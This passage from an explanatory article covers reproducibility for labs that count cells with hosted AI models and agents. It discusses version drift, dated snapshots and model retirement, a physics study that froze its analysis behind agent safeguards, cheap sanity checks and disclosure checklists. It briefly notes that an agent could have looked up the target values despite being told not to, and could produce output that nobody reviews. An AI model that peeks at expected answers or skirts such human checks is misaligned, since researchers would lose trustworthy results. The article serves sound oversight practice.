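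OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22 and, three days later, a fix for a fault that had degraded their understanding of images. OpenAI advised customers to rerun their evaluations. A lab that counted cells with either model both before and after the fix would have used two versions that differed in how well they understood images, under the same model name.

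A lab that uses an agent has to record the version of the agent software as well as the model, because changes to either can affect results. In spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about Claude Code to changes in the software around the model. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write briefly, which lowered scores by 3% in one evaluation. Developers who called the model directly were unaffected.

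A weekly test would probably miss a fault that lasts a few hours, so it is better to include a few known images in every batch, as the Euclid team did to test its volunteers. Tracking the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words is much more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that this method can detect a single step of extra training. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer them.

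Labs can avoid some model changes by requesting a dated snapshot instead of a general name. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) contrasts "gpt-4o", which may point to a newer model later, with "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which stays fixed. Serving bugs can still affect a snapshot, and providers eventually retire it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models but may give only about two weeks for previews. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are due to shut down on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after the date in their snapshot names. After that, other researchers won't be able to use the standard service to repeat counts made with these models.

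Before a model is shut down, the lab should run the old and new versions on the same checked images and on some of the study's own images. If a study is under way, recounting every image with the new version is safer than combining counts from both versions. Venugopal and colleagues suggest open models with frozen weights for work that needs long-term stability, since a lab can keep its own copy.

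### Freezing the analysis

*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to use changeable AI agents without letting them change the result. The team used ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex to reproduce a published simulation of Higgs bosons at a proposed collider. The quantity of interest describes how strongly the two Z bosons from each Higgs decay are entangled.

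The agent's first task was to read the material, write a specification and list anything ambiguous instead of guessing. It had to stop there until a person authorised the next step. The safeguards for the later stages were:

- The team fixed the definitions, selections, order of steps and statistical procedure before evaluating the full set of 200,000 simulated events.
- They fixed the random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a simulation's random choices, so that anyone could generate the same events.
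- They recorded a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the contents change.
- Ordinary scripts calculated every final number from those files. The agent could write the scripts but was never itself the source of a number.
- The agent explored ideas in separate copies and could not overwrite approved files.
- A person had to authorise each large production run and any change to the frozen definitions.

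The results matched the four published values to within 2%. The safeguards were more useful when one selection step seemed to shift the result by 0.66 in an early sample of 1,000 events. The team drew no conclusion from such a small sample. They fixed the definition of the step and measured the shift again in all 200,000 events, where it was 0.043 ± 0.019, about 15 times smaller.

Gao and colleagues told the agent not to look up the published values, but nothing prevented it from doing so. A tenth of the final events came from seeds the team had used during development, so the final sample was not fully independent. This was also a single, closely supervised analysis. Freezing a definition keeps it from changing but doesn't make it correct.

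A counting lab can do the same with its image files, model version, prompt, thresholds, exclusion rules and scripts.

### Checks that cost almost nothing

Software can run most of these checks on every batch, and the agent failures described earlier show why they are worth having:

- The number of rows in the table, the sum of the counts per image and the total in the text all agree.
- Every image appears exactly once. Gao and colleagues checked this for all 200,000 of their events and found none missing or duplicated.
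- No count is negative, no mark is outside the image and no share exceeds 100%.
- No count is physically impossible. A single layer of round nuclei 10 micrometres across can hold at most about 460 in a square field 200 micrometres wide.
- Blank images return zero, or close to it.
- No value repeats suspiciously often. Gao and colleagues dropped one measure of distance to the nearest jet after 37.5% of muons gave exactly zero, because the jets included the muons themselves.

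A person has to do the remaining check by looking at the marks overlaid on the images. A good selection is the images with the highest counts, the lowest, a few zeros and some chosen at random. The lab should record who opened which overlays, because an agent can draw hundreds that nobody looks at.

### What to disclose

For microscopy, the main guidance is a set of checklists by Schmied, Nelson and colleagues (2023), published in *Community-developed checklists for publishing images and image analyses*. The checklists come from QUAREP-LiMi, an international group that works on quality in light microscopy. They have three levels: minimal requirements, which every paper should meet; recommended ones, which make the work easier to understand; and ideal ones, which anticipate future practice. *The reproducibility gap in graph neural network workflows for cell dynamics* applied the checklists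 to a published workflow, checking everything from how its paper reported the data to whether its code ran.

In medicine, *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Models (CREMLS)* merges several earlier checklists into one, and all journals from the publisher JMIR have adopted it. When a study uses a hosted model, Venugopal and colleagues ask authors to report the exact version and the dates of use.

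Drug factories face stricter demands, though inspectors rather than readers see the records. Under the draft Annex 22, a manufacturer must document the intended use, the test data, how many times it has used them, and any exclusions. The draft bars language models from critical uses because they can give different answers to identical inputs, but EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page announced a workshop in June and July 2026 on whether safeguards could make such models acceptable.

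A statement that covers the main points can fit in two paragraphs. Everything in this example is invented, including the numbers:

> We counted intact, in-focus nuclei in 4,000 control and 4,000 treated images, counting a cell in telophase as two. We used network N, version 2.1, on our own computer, with the settings in the supplementary file. An automatic focus test excluded 21 control and 16 treated images. We fixed all settings before learning which images were treated. Two people marked the nuclei in 100 randomly chosen images per condition without seeing the network's marks. Completeness was 92% for control and 90% for treated images, and purity was 95% and 94%. The ratio of network count to true count differed between conditions by 1% (95% interval −2% to +4%), within the 5% limit we had set beforehand. After we corrected the counts using the checked images, the mean was 100.0 ± 2.4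 nuclei per control image and 70.0 ± 2.2 per treated image, a reduction of 30% (95% interval 27% to 33%). The uncorrected means were 96.8 and 67.0. The network gave identical counts for 50 known images in all 12 weekly reruns. After unblinding, we found that one slide had been entered twice. Removing the duplicate changed the reduction from 31% to 30%. The images, marks and code are in repository R.

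For a hosted model, the statement should also give the snapshot name, the dates, the full prompt, the reasoning setting, the size of the images sent and the number of repeats. If an agent did the analysis, readers also need the version of the agent software, the final scripts and a list of the decisions a person approved.
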